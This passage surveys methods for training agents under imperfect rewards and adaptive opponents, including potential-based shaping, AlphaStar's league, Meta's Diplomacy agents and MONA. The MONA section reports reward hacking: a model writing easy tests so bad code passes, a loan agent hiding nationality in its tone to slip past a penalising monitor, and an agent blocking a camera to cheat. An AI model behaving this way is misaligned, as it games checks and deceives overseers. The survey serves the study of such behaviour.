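Language models can now supply the potentials. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, ask a model to score an agent's progress on its current subgoal from 0 to 1. They argue that the best policy stays the same however inaccurate the scores are. In a task with three states, they tried four sets of potentials, including one with values 10 to 20 times as large as the real reward, and none changed the best policy. Such a guarantee would be useful because the subgoals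 were often poor. On 20 tasks, the model's plans covered only about 55% of the subgoals that people had written down and added an average of 5.3 others.

However, the guarantee fails when the subgoal changes. The formula scores the old state and the new one against the same subgoal, so the rewards stop cancelling once the agent moves to the next subgoal. Suppose the score starts at 0 for each subgoal and reaches 1 when the agent completes it. With γ = 1, the agent earns a point per subgoal, as it would from a plain bonus. If the planner keeps adding subgoals, the agent can keep collecting points by never finishing the task. Scoring the new state against the new subgoal would fix this. The three-state test could not reveal the problem because it had no subgoals to switch between.

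This kind of shaping also helps less in practice than one might expect from the theorem. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that its benefit depends on the agent's initial estimates and on the task's own rewards. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that it sped up a humanoid robot's learning only marginally more than ordinary shaping did, although it was less sensitive to the size of the rewards. *HarnessMDP* (2026) extends the theorem to the software that controls language model agents, but its experiments set every potential to zero and reward only the quality of the final result.

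### Shaping when other agents are learning too

*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended the theorem to games. If the other players' strategies are fixed, potential-based rewards add the same constant to the payoff of every strategy a player could choose, so its best reply stays the same. The game's Nash equilibria, where every player is making its best reply, therefore also stay the same.

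But a game can have several equilibria, and shaping can change which one the agents learn. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a game for two learning agents. The first agent can choose a safe option worth 9 points or a risky one. If it chooses the risky one, the agents earn 10 points when their next actions match and lose 10 when they don't. The risky option is better on average only if the chance of matching is above 95%, since 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. Early in training, when the agents act almost at random, the safe option looks much better.

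| Extra reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | To take the risk and match in 72% of cases |
| Potentials that favour matching | To take the risk and match in 100% |
| Potentials that favour a mismatch | To take the safe option |
| Plain bonus for a mismatch | To mismatch, which is not an equilibrium |

With bad potentials, the agents never settled on a mismatch, but they did miss the best outcome. A misleading potential therefore matters more here than in a single-agent task, where it can slow learning but leaves the best policy unchanged. The two agents also had the same interests, whereas a real opponent might try to steer the learning towards an equilibrium that suits it better.

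A more basic limit is that the theorem holds for any final reward the developer supplies, even one that misses the real objective. If an air force rewarded an agent for the share of a capital blacked out, shaping would preserve the best policy for blacking out the capital, whether or not the government ever opened talks.

### Final results and varied opponents

Developers can also reward only winning. The agent then has no reason to pursue a subgoal for its own sake, but it may learn to beat only the opponents it trains against. If it plays only its current self, it can cycle through the same strategies, like a player who learns to beat rock with paper, then paper with scissors, then scissors with rock, forgetting the earlier lessons each time.

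DeepMind built a league of agents to prevent this in AlphaStar, its 2019 program for StarCraft II. The league had main agents, which learned to beat everyone, and exploiters, which looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. Frozen copies of older agents stayed in the league to keep the main agents from forgetting how to beat them. The main agents played difficult opponents more often because each opponent was weighted by (1 − win rate)², using the main agent's win rate against that opponent. If a main agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 30% of the time, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.49, so it plays about 65% of the games chosen this way against the third.

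In DeepMind's own comparisons, agents that trained only against themselves earned high ratings but lost more often to their older versions. Adding exploiters made the main agents stronger. The finished AlphaStar placed above 99.8% of the game's ranked human players. Besides learning from final results, it began by imitating human games and received extra rewards for following human openings.

League training can still leave a simple weakness. In January 2019 the professional player Grzegorz Komincz beat an earlier version of AlphaStar in a live match by repeatedly threatening its base with a few units. AlphaStar kept sending its army back to deal with them and never launched its own attack.

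OpenAI Five, a team of agents for the game Dota 2, used many shaped rewards that were not potential-based. The agents earned 5 points for a win, and also earned points for gold, experience and health. But they lost 0.6 points for killing an enemy hero, because the gold and experience from a kill already earned them a lot. This is nearly the opposite of the capture-the-zone game, where a bonus for kills probably helped produce the best shooters and the fewest wins. The team played about 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against older versions. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0, then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public. Bonuses that are not potential-based can work when developers know a game well and can check the bonuses against the number of wins.

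Later work suggests that variety helps only if it includes the right opponents. Training KataGo's attackers and defenders in turn resembled a small league, yet new attackers could still beat the program in many games. Hösch and colleagues worried that self-play in the capture-the-zone game would produce agents that exploit each other but do badly against anyone else, so they spent half of the end-to-end team's training on a simple scripted opponent. The team still hardly ever beat people. An air force would find it harder to get suitable opponents, because nobody can supply thousands of realistic cabinets to practise on.

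### Planning with a model of how people play

Self-play has a strong theoretical justification in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. In a balanced game of this kind, an agent that reaches an equilibrium can't lose on average, whatever its opponent does. This guarantee doesn't hold when there are more players or when their interests partly overlap. An agent may then learn an equilibrium that works well with copies of itself but badly with people who follow different conventions.

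Researchers at Meta saw this happen in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe and need allies to do well. In 2021 they trained an agent entirely by self-play. It was superhuman in a two-player version of the game, but in the full game its strategy was incompatible with those of agents trained on human games.

Their next agents combined search with imitation. A model trained on human games estimates how likely a person would be to give each order, and the search looks for orders with a higher expected score. The agent then balances the two by choosing each order with a probability proportional to

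human probability × e^(value ÷ λ),

where a larger λ keeps the agent closer to human play. Suppose it has three possible orders.

| Order | Human probability | Estimated value | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 60% | 0.20 | 59% | 47% | under 1% |
| Less usual | 39% | 0.25 | 40% | 51% | 21% |
| Very rare | 1% | 0.30 | 1% | 2% | 79% |

The very rare order has the highest estimated value, but that estimate depends on how the other players will react to an order they almost never see. At λ = 0.1, the agent moves towards the better of the two familiar orders and mostly avoids the very rare one. It would also use the formula to predict the other players, since they too will probably look for good moves without abandoning their habits.

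In 2022 Meta entered two versions of its agent Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. The two versions came first and third by a standard rating. Later that year Cicero, which negotiated in ordinary language, scored more than double the human average over 40 online games and ranked in the top 10% of people who had played more than one game.

These are some of the best results for any method against opponents who adapt freely. But Cicero learned from more than 100,000 human games, and nobody has a comparable record of governments under attack. Unlike KataGo's attackers, Cicero's opponents also had no chance to practise for thousands of games against the system they were trying to beat.

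Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, start from equilibrium play instead of human play. Their program gives a language model the equilibrium strategy and an estimate of the opponent's style, such as a tendency to bluff, and lets the model decide when to depart from the equilibrium. They tested it in three small card and dice games. The table shows the average payoff per game against six fixed styles of opponent.

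| Game | Language model alone | Program trained to play an equilibrium | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc Hold'em (a small form of poker) | 0.78 | 0.91 | 1.14 |
| Liar's Dice | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Goofspiel | 1.44 | 1.08 | 2.74 |

SAGE's results were less consistent against ten other programs, some of which also adapted. In Leduc Hold'em, it made a profit against only five of them. It lost an average of 2.97 per game to a language model that had the equilibrium strategy but no estimate of its opponent's style. Each pairing played only 60 games, but the result fits a familiar problem in game theory, where a player who departs from equilibrium to exploit an opponent's habits can become easier to exploit.

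### Approving steps before their results are known

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to prevent an agent from setting up a trick in one step and profiting from it in a later one. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns to choose actions that raise its total future reward. With MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), the reward for each step is

immediate reward + the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later.

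The agent optimises this reward one step at a time. It can still learn to make long plans, but only if an overseer understands in advance why each step is useful. Later rewards don't count towards earlier steps, so the agent gains nothing from preparing a trick that the overseer doesn't understand.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Two of them used language models, and in those both methods received the same rewards. In the first setting, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, so bad programs passed. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on hidden ones.

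In the second setting, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. The researchers set up the task so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Another model penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion, then used the tone to decide. The MONA agent did not learn to do this, and it scored about as well as an agent could without knowing the nationality.

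In the third, an agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. It could cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the project's released data that the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training, but in none after training with MONA, when it behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases.

The overseer in that comparison had perfect foresight. Heath replaced it with a model that had learned to tell intended behaviour from cheating. The best version never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for only 1,536 steps, versus about a million in the original work. An agent that rarely completes the task has few chances to cheat, so the pilot provides little evidence about whether a learned overseer would be safe.

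MONA can't prevent a trick that takes a single step, such as writing a program that just stores the expected answers. It may also rule out good plans that no overseer would understand, so Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for present systems. When they based approval on what happened after a fixed copy of the model finished the task, the loan agent went back to encoding nationality.

None of the three settings had an opponent, and keeping approval separate from results could be a serious weakness in an adaptive environment. If an overseer believes that blackouts make governments negotiate, a MONA agent will learn to cause blackouts, and its training will not correct the belief when the government buys generators. Adaptive management relies on this kind of correction. Overseers could study past campaigns and revise their views between rounds of training, but their approval would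 then depend partly on results. Wang and colleagues warn that models and their evaluators can adapt to each other and develop the same blind spots.

### Preparing for the worst proxy

An agent can be trained to prepare for the worst true objective consistent with its proxy. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) start from a reference policy, such as the way people already do the job, and assume that the proxy has a known correlation with the true reward under that policy. During training, an imaginary adversary picks the true reward that gives the agent the lowest score while keeping that correlation. The agent learns the policy that does best against this adversary.

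The resulting formula gives a minimum for the true improvement over the reference policy:

rG − √(1 − r²) × √(D − G²).

G is the gain on the proxy, in standard deviations, and D measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved from the reference policy. The table applies the formula to two invented policies.

| Policy | G | D | Minimum improvement if r = 0.9 | Minimum improvement if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
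| Cautious | 1 | 2 | +0.46 | −0.01 |
| Aggressive | 2 | 20 | +0.06 | −1.46 |

The aggressive policy scores twice as well on the proxy, but it has moved so far from familiar behaviour that the proxy predicts the real result much less well. With r = 0.7, even the cautious policy might do slightly worse than the reference. The formula also doesn't apply to situations that the reference policy never reaches, because there are no data on them.

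Liu and colleagues compared their method with ORPO, an earlier method by Laidlaw and colleagues that penalises an agent for moving away from the reference policy. In a traffic simulation with r = 0.3 for both methods, the worst-case score was about −51,000 with ORPO and −268 with the new method. The two methods' scores on the true reward were closer together. Higher is better in every row.

| Simulation | Reference policy | ORPO | Worst-case training |
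|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.0 | 9.1 | 8.2 |
| Language model answers | 16.0 | 16.5 | 16.3 |

ORPO did better in three of the five, but its developers gave it an advantage by choosing its settings based on the true reward. Unlike ORPO, worst-case training beat the reference policy in all five. In the pandemic simulation, ORPO improved the proxy but made the true result worse than before.

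The main difficulty is choosing r. In the traffic simulation, worst-case training scored −750 with r = 0.3, but −1,428 with r = 0.1 and −1,337 with r = 0.9. Either of those last two values would have left the city worse off than the reference policy. Developers can estimate r if they can observe the true reward in a sample of cases, but an air force can't do this for a settlement that has never happened.

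The simulations had no opponents trying to defeat the agent. Worst-case training protects against an unknown objective, but not against people who change their behaviour. As Lucas warned, a correlation that planners measured beforehand may change once people respond. The decision rules in the Kenyan experiment, by contrast, anticipated how people would respond but took the quantity to be predicted as given.

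### What each method needs

| Method | What developers must know | Main cost | Where it fails | Tests against adaptive opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | The true final reward | Designing the potentials | The final reward is wrong, or the agents learn a poor equilibrium | One small game with a learning partner |
| League training | Who wins, and which opponents to include | Very large amounts of computing | Real opponents use a strategy missing from the league | Yes, against people in StarCraft II |
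| Search with a human model | The final score and how people usually act | Large records of human behaviour | People leave their usual patterns | Yes, against people in Diplomacy |
| MONA | Which steps look useful in advance | The overseer's time, and good plans it can't follow | The trick takes one step, or the overseer's theory is wrong | No |
| Worst-case training | A reference policy and the proxy's correlation with the objective | Some performance, if the proxy was good | The correlation is wrong or changes | No |

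Developers could combine some of these methods. For example, they could add potential-based rewards to a league without changing what counts as winning. MONA would be harder to combine with a league, because a league trains agents on the results of whole games, which MONA deliberately keeps out of training.

The main gap is that almost every test has a clear final score. Even in Diplomacy, the test closest to politics, players can count who controls the most territory. Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon had no such count, and people still dispute its result. The methods that did well against human opponents had an exact definition of winning. MONA and worst-case training are meant for imperfect rewards, but their developers still used hidden tests or a simulator's true reward to check whether they worked, and those checks involved no opponents.

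An agent that handles customer complaints would face both problems. Its developers could use MONA to stop it from steering customers towards questions that are easy to close. Customers might still send more angry messages after learning that these bring faster refunds. The company would then have to decide whether the extra refunds were good service, without a final score to settle the question.
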